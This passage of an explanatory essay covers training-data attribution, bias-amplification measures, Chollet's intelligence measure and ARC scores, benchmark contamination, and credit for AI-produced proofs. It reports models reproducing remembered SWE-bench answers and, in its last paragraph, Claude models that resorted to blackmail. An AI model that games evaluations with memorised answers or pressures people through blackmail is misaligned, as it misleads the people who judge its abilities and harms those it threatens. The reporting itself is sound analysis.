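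Methods from the same family agreed moderately well on their rankings, while methods from different families agreed little. The rank correlation between gradient-based and embedding-based methods was negligible. Schoenegger and Roth also used one method's scores to predict which of two documents another method would rank higher, where guessing is right half the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only when both methods came from the same family. The only pairs from different families to exceed 65% combined an embedding-based method with one that counts shared words.

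They warn that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supports their claim. For example, a publisher seeking payment could use text matching to show that a model's answer resembles its articles, and the developer could reply with gradient scores close to zero. Both could report their results accurately. We can't tell from the study which of them to believe, because it compared the methods only with each other, not with the effects of retraining. In a real dispute, the two sides could agree on a method before seeing any scores, then test it by removing the top-ranked documents and retraining a smaller model. This wouldn't settle what happened in the larger model, but it would reveal if the method finds only resemblance.

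### Deleting an example or rewriting it

A developer that finds a bad training example can correct it instead of deleting it, and the effect may be very different. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, studied how four language models learned to decline questions that nobody can answer. They used EK-FAC to find the fine-tuning examples that supposedly most helped or harmed this behaviour. Changing 2.5% of the data at a time, they deleted the selected examples, doubled their weight, or rewrote the responses to encourage or discourage declining. They did the same to random examples for comparison.

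Deleting the examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes opposite to the prediction. Rewriting the same examples changed the behaviour strongly in the intended direction, and by more than rewriting random examples did.

Luo and colleagues then repeated the experiment on the refusal of harmful requests, using a model with 7 billion parameters. On one set of harmful prompts, its safety score was 0.792 before any intervention. Deleting either the examples that supposedly supported refusal or those that supposedly undermined it changed the score to 0.784. Rewriting the supporting examples as clear refusals raised the score to 0.880, and rewriting them to comply with the requests lowered it to 0.334. But rewriting random examples to comply lowered it almost as far, to 0.346. On those prompts, whether the new responses refused or complied mattered much more than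 which examples were rewritten. The choice of examples mattered more on another benchmark, where rewriting the supporting examples to comply gave a score of 0.416 and rewriting random ones gave 0.631.

The effect of an example therefore depends on what would take its place. A forum post about stopping medication may have almost no effect on Model A compared with leaving the post out, but a large effect compared with replacing it with a neurologist's answer to the same question. A low influence score is at best evidence that deleting the post wouldn't have prevented the harmful advice. The developer might still have prevented it by correcting the post.

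### What a score can support

Suppose an expert reports that the forum has an attribution score of 0.6 for Model A's harmful answer. If the score is in percentage points, it means that training the model in the same way without the forum would have lowered the rate of harmful answers by an estimated 0.6 points, from 2% to 1.4%. It does not mean that the forum bears 60% of the blame. The expert should also say what, if anything, would have replaced the forum, and whether the estimate is for this particular model or for the average over many seeds.

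A causal estimate of this kind doesn't measure anyone's share of the blame, even if it uses Shapley values. Shapley values divide up a change in the model's output, and people can contribute to that change without doing anything wrong. For example, a medical leaflet that quotes a dangerous myth to refute it could conceivably make the myth more probable in the model's answers. If the leaflet had the same effect as a post recommending the myth, it would get the same score, even though its author was trying to protect patients.

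These methods also treat everything except the data as fixed. Ilyas and Engstrom, for example, define the learning algorithm to include every part of the training set-up except the data. If Model B gives its harmful answer because its developer rewarded cheerful replies, a search of the pretraining text will still rank some documents highest, whether or not they contributed to the answer. The same would have happened in a search for the source of OpenAI's goblins.

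A good estimate can still count for or against an accusation. If the harmful answer is just as common after retraining without the forum, the developer can't be at fault for causing the harm by including the forum. If the answer nearly disappears, including the forum made a difference. The estimate doesn't show whether the developer could have foreseen or avoided the harm, so we also need to know what the developer had tested and what it could have filtered out. An attribution score also can't separate the developer's responsibility from that of the people who wrote the posts, because Model A would have turned out the same if those people had never written the posts or if the developer had left them out.

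## Measuring whether a model exaggerates the patterns in its data

Researchers use data attribution to look for the training examples behind an output. They can also compare a model's outputs with its training data as a whole to see whether a pattern in the data is stronger in the outputs. When the pattern links a social group to something else, such as women to cooking, they call the increase bias amplification. Measuring it is the most developed formal version of relative assessment, and the baseline is usually the training data.

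### The cooking pictures

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, studied image-recognition models, one of which labels the activity in a photograph and the person doing it. They define the bias of an activity towards women as the share of its pictures that have a woman in the active role:

*b*(cooking, woman) = *c*(cooking, woman) / [*c*(cooking, woman) + *c*(cooking, man)]

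Here *c* is a count of pictures. In the training set, 33% of the cooks were men. In new pictures, the trained model labelled only 16% of the cooks as men, so the bias towards women rose from 0.67 to 0.84.

Zhao and colleagues calculated an overall score by taking the gender that each activity leaned towards in the training data, subtracting that gender's share in the data from its share in the model's labels, and averaging the differences. The average across 212 activities was 0.050, or 5 percentage points. A second model, which labelled objects, scored 0.036. Activities that were already lopsided in the training data tended to be more so in the model's labels, though fewer than half of the activities showed any amplification.

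The calculation assumes that the new pictures resemble the training pictures. That was reasonable here, because both came from the same collection, but it often isn't when people use a model in ways its developers didn't plan.

### Two faults in the first measure

Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias Amplification*, found that the 2017 measure can get the direction of a bias wrong when one group is much larger than the other. In the object dataset, men appear in 56% of the pictures with ovens, so the measure classifies ovens as associated with men. But men appear in about 71% of all the pictures, so ovens are actually associated with women. The model strengthened that association, but the measure recorded a reduction in bias.

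The other fault is that the measure merges two kinds of error. A model may see a woman and wrongly report an oven, or see an oven and wrongly report a woman. Wang and Russakovsky score these separately. For the effect of a group *A* on a label *T*, they start with

Δ = P(model reports *T*, given *A*) − P(*T* is really there, given *A*)

If *A* and *T* occur together more often than chance would predict, so that P(*A* and *T*) > P(*A*)P(*T*), Δ keeps its sign. Otherwise its sign is reversed. The score is the average of these values over all pairs of groups and labels. Swapping *A* and *T* in the formula for Δ gives the score for the other kind of error.

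In one of their numerical examples, with ovens added here, a dataset has 90 pictures of men, 30 of them with an oven, and 30 pictures of women, 20 of them with an oven. A model labels everyone's gender correctly but predicts an oven in every picture of a woman and in no picture of a man.

- Men appear in 30 of the 50 real oven pictures, so the old measure again treats ovens as male. Their share falls from 0.6 to 0, and the score is −0.6, apparently a large improvement.
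- On the new measure, the rate of reported ovens for women rises from ⅔ to 1, which counts as +⅓. For men it falls from ⅓ to 0. Men and ovens occur together less than chance would predict, so this also counts as +⅓. The average is +⅓.
- The score for the other kind of error is 0, because the model made no mistakes about gender.

Measuring errors in the gender labels separately from errors in the object labels shows which ones need fixing. Zhao and colleagues had reported that the model exaggerated the link between men and keyboards. Wang and Russakovsky found that it reported keyboards too rarely in men's pictures, but labelled too many people with keyboards as men. A better keyboard detector therefore wouldn't have fixed the exaggeration. The model labelled 75.6% of people as men when 71.2% were. Moving the cut-off for that label until the proportions matched reduced the old amplification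 score from 0.040 to 0.001, so the badly placed cut-off had caused most of the measured amplification.

They also warn that equally accurate training runs can have considerably different amplification scores just because their random seeds differ. A score from a single run may therefore be weak evidence about the data or the method.

### Why models exaggerate

Some exaggeration comes from having to give one answer. Suppose two thirds of the cooks in a model's training data are women, and the model has to label a picture too blurred to show who is cooking. "Woman" is the best guess for every such picture. If half the pictures were like this and the model labelled the other half correctly, the share of men would fall from 33% in the data to 16.5% in the model's labels, almost exactly the fall that Zhao and colleagues measured. Their model may not have worked this way, but a model can clearly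 exaggerate a pattern just by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

In *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (2022), Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues tested several possible causes by creating a bias they could control. They divided pictures of everyday objects and animals into two arbitrary classes and turned some of the pictures into negatives. In one version, 20% of the first class and 80% of the second were negatives. The model had to learn the classes, but it was much easier to learn whether a picture was a negative, which usually indicated the correct class.

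Early in training, the model relied heavily on the easy clue and amplified the bias strongly. As it learned to recognise the objects themselves, the amplification fell, although it rose slightly again near the end. Hall and colleagues also swapped the roles, so that the model had to identify negatives and the objects were the misleading clue. This time the model weakened the bias early in training. In another experiment, they blended two pictures, one showing the class and the other the group, and amplification appeared when the group picture was more visible. Amplification therefore seems to depend heavily on how hard the group is to recognise relative to how hard the task is.

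Amplification also depended on the size of the model. Small models amplified the bias because they could learn little beyond the easy clue. Amplification fell as models grew and then rose again, perhaps because the largest could use both kinds of clue to become more confident. Hall and colleagues found only a weak relation between amplification and overconfidence, which they measured as the gap between how confident a model is and how often it is right. Beyond a certain point, more training data reduced amplification. Having very little data also reduced it, probably because a model that has barely learned a pattern can't exaggerate it. The setting that minimised amplification differed from the one that maximised accuracy, so a developer may have to choose between them.

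These were small models and artificial groups, but Iofinova, Peste and Alistarh (2023), in *Bias in Pruned Vision Models*, found something similar with photographs of celebrities. Pruning a model means setting many of its parameters to zero to reduce the computation it needs. This did little harm until more than about 95% of the parameters were zero, when amplification increased for some groups. They also noticed that it was often hard to tell from the mouth alone whether someone was wearing lipstick, which could lead a model to rely on the person's apparent gender.

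The settings of a model that generates text or images can push it towards its likeliest answers. A language model's temperature, for example, controls how random its choices are. At a temperature of 1, a model that gives "she" a probability of 67% and "he" 33% will choose "she" 67% of the time. At 0.5, the software squares both probabilities and rescales them to total 100%, which raises the share of "she" to 80%. Image generators have comparable settings. *How I Met Your Bias* (Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues, 2025) shows that the same trained model can either amplify a bias or reduce it when only the procedure for producing pictures changes. An amplification score therefore describes a model together with its settings, because changing the settings can change the score without any new training.

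### When users write differently from the training data

*The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (Seshadri, Singh and Elazar, 2023) compared pictures of people in 62 occupations made by the image generator Stable Diffusion with training pictures whose captions named the same occupations. On average, the share of women in an occupation was 12.57 percentage points further from 50% in the generated pictures than in the training pictures.

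Women made up 25% of the engineers in the training pictures but only 10% of those in the generated ones. But people often mention gender in a caption when it is unexpected. Captions identified 68% of female mechanics as women, for example, but only 30% of male mechanics as men. Women made up 40% of the engineers whose captions mentioned gender and 10% of those whose captions didn't. The prompt "a photo of the face of an engineer" doesn't mention gender either, so we should expect a model that copies its data to generate 10% women.

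Seshadri and colleagues then changed the comparison step by step:

| Training pictures and prompts compared | Average amplification, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| All captions naming the occupation, short prompts | 12.57 |
| Only captions that don't mention gender | 8.66 |
| Only captions worded most like the prompts | 6.76 |
| Both restrictions | 4.35 |
| The training captions themselves used as prompts | 0.68 |

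The result in the last row is partly due to the many captions that specify which gender to draw. Using only captions that don't, the figure was 2.05. Some amplification remained, but most of the original figure came from comparing unlike things. *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (2026), a survey, repeats this mistake by giving the fall from 25% to 10% as its example of amplification.

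Viewers of the generated pictures still see nine male engineers for every female engineer. The corrected comparison changes only the explanation for this imbalance and perhaps how to fix it.

### Recent measurements

*Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) claims that studies typically find stronger biases in language models than in their training data. The studies that can check this against published data have more mixed results.

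In *How Far Can Bias Go?*, Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) examined an early Olmo model with 7 billion parameters. They searched its training text for 220 occupations and counted the male and female words in the same sentences. Only 28 occupations appeared more often with female words. Women were less represented in the data than in the American workforce, and slightly less again in the text the base model generated, whatever the sampling settings. Fine-tuning increased the representation of women but left the stereotypes about which jobs they do. The comparison with the data is rough because a sentence like "He called the nurse" counts as linking nurses with men, so the slight difference between the data and the generated text could come from the counting method.

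Olmo 3 leans the other way, towards women. Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, asked its 7-billion-parameter version for stories about people in 15 occupations without stating their gender. Compared with the base model, the odds that the character was a woman were 2.31 times as high after fine-tuning, 2.77 times after training on preferred and rejected answers, and 3.14 times after reinforcement learning. If the base model made half the characters in a job women, odds 3.14 times as high would raise that share to 76%. The finished model's characters were women more often than American workers are in all but the most male-dominated jobs, but its carpenters and mechanics were still the least likely to be women.

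The fine-tuning examples don't explain the change. They contained only 7.7% more female words than male ones, and most of the 15 occupations appeared mainly with men. Copying them would, if anything, have moved the stories towards men. Part of the first jump may come from the test itself, because the base model had to continue a first-person description while the later versions followed an instruction. The later versions all received the same kind of prompt, but the differences between them are small relative to the uncertainty.

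Counting women also doesn't show how the model writes about them. When Gadhia and colleagues did state the character's gender, every later stage of training made the stories about men more varied in content. Fine-tuning increased variety less in the stories about women, and the other two stages produced no clear increase.

A model can also depart from its data without exaggerating it, for example by reversing a pattern, and "amplification" is the wrong word for that. *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* (2026) examines ClinicalBERT, a language model for medical notes. Of the model's significant associations between patient groups and descriptions, 65.6% contradicted the training notes, and for Black patients the figure was 80%. The audit attributes most of the bias to the model itself. But ClinicalBERT started from a model that had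 already learned from general text, so some of these associations may come from data outside the comparison.

### Data, the world or justice

Wang and Russakovsky scored the same outputs from FitBERT, a model that fills in missing words, against four baselines. The score measures how strongly an occupation affects the model's choice of pronoun.

| Baseline | Score | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
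| English Wikipedia, part of the training data | 0.037 | Did the model strengthen a pattern it learned from? |
| The American workforce in 2016 | −0.125 | Does the model exaggerate real differences between jobs? |
| "He" and "she" equally often | 0.137 | How far is the model from treating two pronouns equally? |
| "He", "she" and "they" equally often | 0.091 | How far is it from treating three pronouns equally? |

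FitBERT exaggerates stereotypes relative to three of these baselines and understates them relative to the other. Even the workforce score doesn't show the model's general preference for "he", because that preference increases the bias for some jobs and reduces it for others, and the effects roughly cancel out. All the scores are correct, but quoting one without its baseline could mislead people.

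The best reason to compare a model with its data is that this suggests where to look for a problem, as with the two medical models. If a model exaggerates patterns in its data, the cause may be the training method, a threshold or the sampling settings.

The comparison is a poor test of whether the model treats people well. Suppose a company's managers used to hire 30% of the qualified men who applied and 10% of the equally qualified women. A model that copies those rates exactly has an amplification score of zero, but for every 1,000 qualified women who apply, it rejects 200 whom it would have hired at the men's rate. If it hired 15% of the women instead, it would be credited with reducing the bias but would still reject 150. Model A, the medical model with the worse training data, also improved on its data and still misled patients.

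A real case is COMPAS, a tool used in American courts to predict whether defendants will reoffend. Wang and Russakovsky found almost no amplification at nearly every threshold for calling someone high risk. But among defendants who didn't reoffend, the tool wrongly classed people from one racial group as high risk much more often than people from another. The data came from arrest records, which can reflect biased policing, so matching them is not a sensible goal.

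The baseline data can also become more biased over time. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* describes a loop in which biased outputs influence people and end up in the data for later models. If a stereotype starts at 60% and each of five successive models adds 4 points to what it learned, the fifth will be at 80%, but comparing it with its own training data will show an increase of only 4 points.

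Comparing a model's outputs with the world as it is avoids that problem and tests whether they are accurate. *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025) found no systematic age difference between working women and men in the US census. Yet women looked younger than men across nearly 1.4 million online images and videos, and nine language models associated women with youth. According to a summary by Nature Asia, ChatGPT also generated roughly 40,000 CVs for 54 occupations and made the women 1.6 years younger than the men on average. A model that exactly reproduced the internet's age gap would not exaggerate the pattern in its data, but it would still be wrong about the workforce.

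This baseline can also be used when a developer keeps its training data secret. *BAFIS* (Klassert, Ulges and Fu, 2026) compared five image generators, including Midjourney and DALL-E 3, with German employment statistics and found systematic biases. But whether a picture counts as biased may depend on whether the baseline is German or American. Accuracy about the world is also only sometimes desirable. A model is right to predict that women wear earrings more often than men, as Iofinova and colleagues point out. But a hiring tool that rejects a woman because few women currently do the job treats her unfairly, even if its statistics are right. Gadhia and colleagues therefore use the labour statistics as a reference point and not as a target.

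A standard of justice is the right test for decisions about jobs, loans or bail because it concerns what people are owed, but it is also the hardest standard to agree on. One candidate is equal shares, which aren't always just or even sensible. For example, a model illustrating a report on how few women become mechanics shouldn't make half the mechanics women. Hall and colleagues point out that equalising how often two groups get a good outcome can also conflict with the reasonable demand that a given score mean the same thing for both groups. Measuring the training data can't settle which demand matters more.

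If a company's hiring model fails such a standard, the data baseline can still help the company choose a fix. If the model only copied past managers' bias, the company needs different training examples or a different objective. If the model exaggerated that bias, moving a threshold might remove some of the harm, but the managers' own bias would remain.

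## Credit for abilities, discoveries and good conduct

When a hiring model copies hiring managers' bias, we look to its training data for the cause. Successes can come from the data too. A model that fixes a difficult bug may have worked out the solution or reproduced it from its training data, and the answer looks the same either way. Anyone deciding whether to trust the model with the next bug should care a great deal which it was, even though it doesn't matter to someone who only needs this one fixed.

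### Buying skill with data

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the computer scientist François Chollet argues that skill at a task isn't evidence of intelligence unless we know how the system acquired it. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it using abilities that would also help with many other things. A chess program needs none of those abilities. IBM's Deep Blue could only play chess when it beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, and Chollet attributes the intelligence to the engineers who built it.

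Developers can also increase a system's skill by giving it more training data. Chollet imagines a table that stores every past situation with the right action for it. In a new situation, it looks up the most similar stored one and repeats that action. With enough entries the table could master any video game, but it would be no better at generalising after a billion entries than after a thousand. OpenAI Five, a system that beat top human players at the game Dota 2, trained on 45,000 years of play, but only on a version of the game with 16 of its more than 100 characters. Once the public could play against it, ordinary players found reliable ways to beat it within days.

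Chollet therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system turns what it already knows, and what it then experiences, into skill at new tasks. In simplified form, each task contributes

skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

to the system's score, which is an average over many tasks, weighted by how much we value each one. Chollet measures everything except skill as an amount of information. Suppose the shortest program that does a task well enough is 1,000 bits long.

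- Priors are the share of those bits that the system in effect has before it starts practising.
- Experience is the share that practice supplies, counting only information that is relevant and new to the system. If a slow learner needs the same lesson five times, all five count.
- Generalisation difficulty is the share that is still missing if we have the system's starting state and the simplest program that would have been perfect in practice. It is zero if that program is already good enough for the test.

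Suppose two systems each start with 100 of the 1,000 bits and reach the same skill at an equally difficult task. One needs 100 bits of experience and the other 500. Their denominators are 0.2 and 0.6, so the first scores three times as high.

Chollet's measure assesses a system's ability relative to the information it received. This baseline suits the measure's purpose, which is to find out how the system will cope with tasks that nobody has prepared it for. But a high score doesn't show who deserves the credit. Chollet deliberately leaves a system's built-in ways of learning out of the priors, because they are what he wants to measure. A language model's ways of learning come from its designers and its earlier training, so if it learns efficiently, that may be more to their credit than to its own.

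### What the ARC tests show

No general procedure can find the shortest program for a task, so nobody can calculate Chollet's score exactly. As a practical substitute, he designed a set of puzzles called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). The test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The puzzles require no language or schooling. They assume only knowledge that people seem to be born with, for example that objects don't suddenly vanish.

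The latest version, ARC-AGI-3, uses interactive environments. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the leading AI models scored under 1%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100% on a test setup adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results that Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). On the standard setup, Astra scored 70.3%, below the 79% that Mowshowitz reports for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026).

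Changing the setup therefore raised the same model's score by about 30 points. Whether the model should get credit for those points depends on what the setup does. If it contains hints about how the environments work, the engineers have supplied some of the priors. If it only lets the model keep better notes between moves, it is more like giving an exam candidate scrap paper. The model and its setup did achieve the 100% together, but comparing it with Fable's 79% would be unfair.

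In 2019 Chollet thought that deep learning systems were conceptually similar to his lookup table. The November scores are hard to reconcile with that view, because a table would be nearly useless in an environment unlike anything it had stored. The scores don't measure efficiency, though. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of ARC results, found that systems with similar accuracy differed more than a thousandfold in efficiency. The survey compared their costs, but Chollet's definition is based on information, and the public doesn't know how much relevant information went into training Astra or Fable. A developer could also generate any number of practice puzzles and use them to train a system for ARC itself. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises a related concern that such a test may measure aptitude for one kind of puzzle rather than general intelligence.

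### Remembering the answer

The crudest way to get a right answer from a model is to train it on that answer. A model has memorised a text if it reproduces that particular text instead of applying what it learned more generally. Word-for-word reproduction doesn't prove memorisation. A model can complete a proverb without having memorised any particular page that quotes it, because thousands of other pages quote it too.

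Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, deal with this by comparing models that trained on a text with models that didn't:

memorisation of *x* = average accuracy on *x* after training with *x* − average accuracy on *x* after training without *x*

Researchers estimate how much models memorize a text with a method from data attribution. They train many models on random subsets of the data, then compare how well the models that trained on the text predict it with how well the others do. If models predict 95% of the words of a page of proverbs after training on it and 94% otherwise, the page's score is 1 percentage point. If they predict 90% of a private letter after training on it and 20% otherwise, its score is 70 points. Training many copies of the largest models would cost too much, so researchers usually test those models by giving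 them the start of a training document and checking whether they continue it word for word.

Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in the training data. Someone with access to the data can search it for long strings of words that also appear in the test. Test writers can put a unique marker, called a canary string, in every file so that developers can find the files and filter them out. Someone without access to the data can only look for evidence in the model's behavior.

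OpenAI relied on that kind of evidence when it abandoned SWE-bench Verified. The industry had used this set of 500 real programming problems from public software projects to compare models since 2024. A model solves a problem if its code change passes tests it hasn't seen. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the company became suspicious because GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems it considered almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a parameter called "edit_only", which the problem description didn't clearly specify. The model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from a later release of the software.

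OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three other models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns about each problem. GPT-5 had the official solutions, so another model checked that it hadn't revealed too much. All three models could reproduce the official fix or exact details of the problem statement for at least some problems. Gemini 3 Flash did so when given little more than a problem's identification number, and Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word.

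Engineers also reviewed 138 problems that an older model often failed, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82. Most of the flawed problems had tests that rejected correct solutions, for example because they didn't use a function name that the problem never mentioned. If nobody could pass those 82 without inside knowledge, an uncontaminated model could score at most 83.6%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%. A score above that limit would be evidence that a model remembered the answers.

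The probing proves that the models had seen some problems, but not how much this raised their scores. OpenAI therefore stopped reporting the benchmark instead of publishing corrected scores. It recommended SWE-bench Pro, where it found fewer and milder signs of contamination. OpenAI later estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken as well.

Relative assessment works well for test scores because a score is supposed to predict how a model will handle new problems, and remembered answers make that prediction unreliable. But an answer has the same effects whether the model remembered it or worked it out. A remembered fix still repairs the software, and a remembered recipe for a poison is still dangerous.

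### Who proved the theorem

Contamination can't explain a model's proof of an open problem, unless someone had already solved it in a paper that others overlooked. AI has now produced many such proofs. *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026) describes the most famous. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis "working with Claude", and published a computer-checkable proof 17 million lines long.

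Mathematicians disagree about whose name belongs on such work. According to Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (2026), OpenAI signs papers as a company and Anthropic lists Claude as the author. The difference came up in May over a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. Computational Complexity's *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026) reports that the paper disproving it names only "OpenAI". Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI objected to singling out the researchers who had prompted the model and checked the proof, because he considered the result an achievement of the whole company. A reader of Computational Complexity then pointed out that Anthropic had announced another disproof, with Claude as its author.

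The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, which mathematicians and other scholars published in June 2026, rejects both practices. It has 4,445 signatories, and the International Mathematical Union has endorsed it. The signatories hold that credit and responsibility should stay with humans in the mathematical community, and that AI may obscure the collective human labour behind a result but doesn't replace it.

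OpenAI replied in August when it released *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. It took responsibility for the proofs' correctness but attributed the arguments to its system, saying that claiming human authorship would misrepresent how they came about. In Silicon Reckoner's *Quick clarification on authorship*, Michael Harris, a mathematician who helped write the Declaration, quotes a colleague's complaint that OpenAI was cleverly taking "all responsibility and no credit".

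Harris notes that the Association for Computing Machinery, a major computer science publisher, requires an author to be an identifiable human, to have made a substantial intellectual contribution, and to take full responsibility for the content. He concludes that OpenAI will have to name human authors to publish in the association's journals. But the same rules forbid naming people who didn't contribute enough. If OpenAI's description is accurate, its staff meet every condition except substantial contribution, and its model meets at most that one, so nobody qualifies as an author.

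The rules assume that whoever finds an argument can also answer for it, which used to be a safe assumption. One of Harris's readers defends it on principle, arguing that credit for a paper's merits should go to whoever will take the blame for its faults. It is fair to ask this of a company that wants the credit. But whoever answers for an argument need not have found it, just as a newspaper editor answers for an unsigned article that someone else wrote.

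Harris himself calls the Declaration's position political, meaning that it doesn't follow from a universal concept of an author. Mathematicians may have good reasons to adopt it, such as keeping someone accountable for errors. But a policy can't change who or what found a proof, so a paper should also describe what the people and the model each did, and more and more papers do. Abrishami's *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use* reports that the share had been 4% in April, and that 6% credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research. By late November, Quanta put the share disclosing AI contributions at about half.

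Guo (2026), in *Evaluating mathematical merit*, proposes judging mathematicians by what remains of a paper after subtracting everything that standard AI tools could reproduce, even if a person did it by hand. Guo would credit only the indispensable human input, such as choosing the problem or making the decisive observation. This measures a person against current AI tools, so the baseline moves with every new model. If a mathematician spends a year proving a lemma and a model that can prove it comes out the day before she submits her paper, Guo would give her no credit for the proof. This rule may help a journal decide what to print, but it is a strange way to judge how good a mathematician she is.

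### Debts to earlier work

The Declaration also objects that models trained on published mathematics often fail to cite the people whose work they draw on. According to Torres (2026), in *No. 031*, volunteers are revising the mathematical papers that OpenAI released in October, partly because the citations were incomplete.

Human mathematicians owe just as much to earlier work. Grigori Perelman proved the Poincaré conjecture by completing a programme that Richard Hamilton had begun, and turned down a million-dollar prize partly because he thought Hamilton deserved as much credit. Bachman points out in *The Leiden Declaration* that mathematicians normally cite a result they use directly but not the results behind it, so older work gradually loses credit even when no AI is involved.

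Mathematicians get credit for new proofs even when they learned the methods from others, so a model's debt to its sources is a poor reason to deny that its proof is new. The sources are still worth looking for because of that debt. People can often say where they got an idea, but a model may use one without any record of where it learned it. The Declaration asks human authors to search for the sources and to state openly when they can't find them. Data attribution might suggest candidates, but a training example that influenced the model isn't necessarily the source of an idea in the proof.

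A separate complaint is that developers used people's work without permission. The Declaration calls on publishers to let mathematicians refuse to have their work used in training. Artists and novelists make the same demand, which raises the question of why training an AI should require permission when they learned from other people's work without asking.

The philosopher James McIntyre offered two answers in 2026, which *Inspirational Responsibility, Intellectual Property, and AI Training* (Bozenhard, 2026) summarises and then criticises. McIntyre first supposes that creators have strong rights over their work, similar to patents. A human reader's right to freedom of thought would usually outweigh these rights, but a model has no moral status and so no such right. He ends up doubting that creators have rights that strong, and prefers an argument from property. A gallery may let visitors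 look at its paintings but forbid photographs, and similarly a website's owner may admit human readers but exclude programs that collect training data.

Bozenhard objects that this protects the owner of the website, who often isn't the artist. McIntyre expects artists to negotiate, but only a few famous artists have the power to. Meta, for example, trains AI on public Instagram and Facebook posts going back to 2007, and in many countries users have no practical way to refuse. An artist who leaves Instagram in protest loses much of her audience.

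Bozenhard argues that human learning differs from machine learning because human creators have what he calls inspirational responsibility, a responsibility for how they use each other's work. It has a moral side, which plagiarists violate, and an aesthetic side, which lets us praise James Joyce for what he did with Homer in *Ulysses* and criticise a writer of fan fiction for adding nothing interesting. We can even ask someone to justify reading a book of misogynistic jokes. Bozenhard argues that creative life depends on people holding each other responsible in these ways. Models can't be responsible, so he thinks restricting their training needn't restrict human learning.

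The argument depends on the premise that AI can't be responsible, which Bozenhard supports mainly by noting that it is widely held. A footnote mentions that Altehenger and colleagues disagree. If they are right about some systems, the argument no longer distinguishes those systems from human artists. But an illustrator who has lost her income to a model that imitates her style would have the same grievance whether or not the model was responsible for anything, which suggests that her grievance isn't about the model's lack of responsibility.

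The premise may not be enough even if it is true. Toddlers aren't responsible for what they learn from picture books, and nobody wants to restrict their reading. Bozenhard could reply that toddlers are persons who will become responsible, but then responsibility at the time of learning isn't what matters. A model's training also involves responsible people, the developers who decide which works to copy. Bozenhard considers this reply about objectionable training data, and worries that so many people would share the responsibility that there would be too much of it. That worry is a reason to work out who is responsible for what, but it doesn't show that the developer has less to justify than a plagiarist does.

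### Praise for goodness that was trained in

Suppose a developer trains a model to warn people with epilepsy not to stop their medication suddenly, and the model reliably does so. The Control Principle treats praise and blame alike, so if a bad upbringing excuses a person's bad conduct, the model's training also removes its credit for these warnings.

Susan Wolf argued in *Asymmetrical Freedom* (1980) that praise and blame have different conditions. When people say that someone couldn't hurt a fly, they are praising him, even though they mean he couldn't have done otherwise. If a friend brings you a present and says he couldn't resist buying it, you don't think him less generous. But if a thief really couldn't resist stealing, most of us would hesitate to blame him.

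Wolf explains the difference with one requirement for responsibility, the ability to do the right thing for the right reasons. Someone who does this clearly has the ability and can deserve praise, even if her character and upbringing made any other choice impossible. Someone whose character and upbringing made it impossible to do right lacks the ability, so she doesn't deserve blame for acting badly.

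A well-known case by Harry Frankfurt seems to count against the second half. Jones decides to kill someone, unaware that Black would have forced him to if he had hesitated. Jones couldn't have avoided the killing, but he seems fully to blame because Black never intervened. Wolf can reply that Jones could still see the reasons against killing, and that Black would only have stopped him from acting on them. This reply saves her view, but it means that what matters is whether someone can recognise and respond to reasons, not whether they had another option.

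If Wolf is right, training doesn't by itself rule out praise for a model. The model does have to give its warning for the right reasons, and an engineer can gather some evidence of this by changing the case so that those reasons no longer apply. Suppose a patient writes that her doctor has told her to stop a new drug at once because of a dangerous rash. A model that still gives the usual warning against stopping is repeating a formula, while one that urges her to follow the doctor's instruction and asks whether she has a replacement is at least responding to what makes the warning good advice. Whether any current model does this in the way praise requires is unsettled, because its abilities are still debated.

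Wolf's requirement also doesn't depend on how surprising the good conduct is. Models A and B each give the safe answer in 98% of relevant conversations, so if either deserves praise for it, both do, even though Model A learned from much worse data. We sometimes think more highly of a person who stays honest in a family of crooks, but mainly because we assume she had to resist them, and Model A didn't resist its forum. If neurologists corrected its answers during later training, any extra credit belongs to them and to whoever hired them.

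## When a developer says the training data caused the misbehaviour

The people who train a model can deserve credit for its good conduct and blame for its bad conduct. But other people wrote much of what the model learns from, and a developer whose model misbehaves may say that this text caused the misbehaviour. Anthropic did so in May 2026 when explaining why some of its Claude models had resorted to blackmail.

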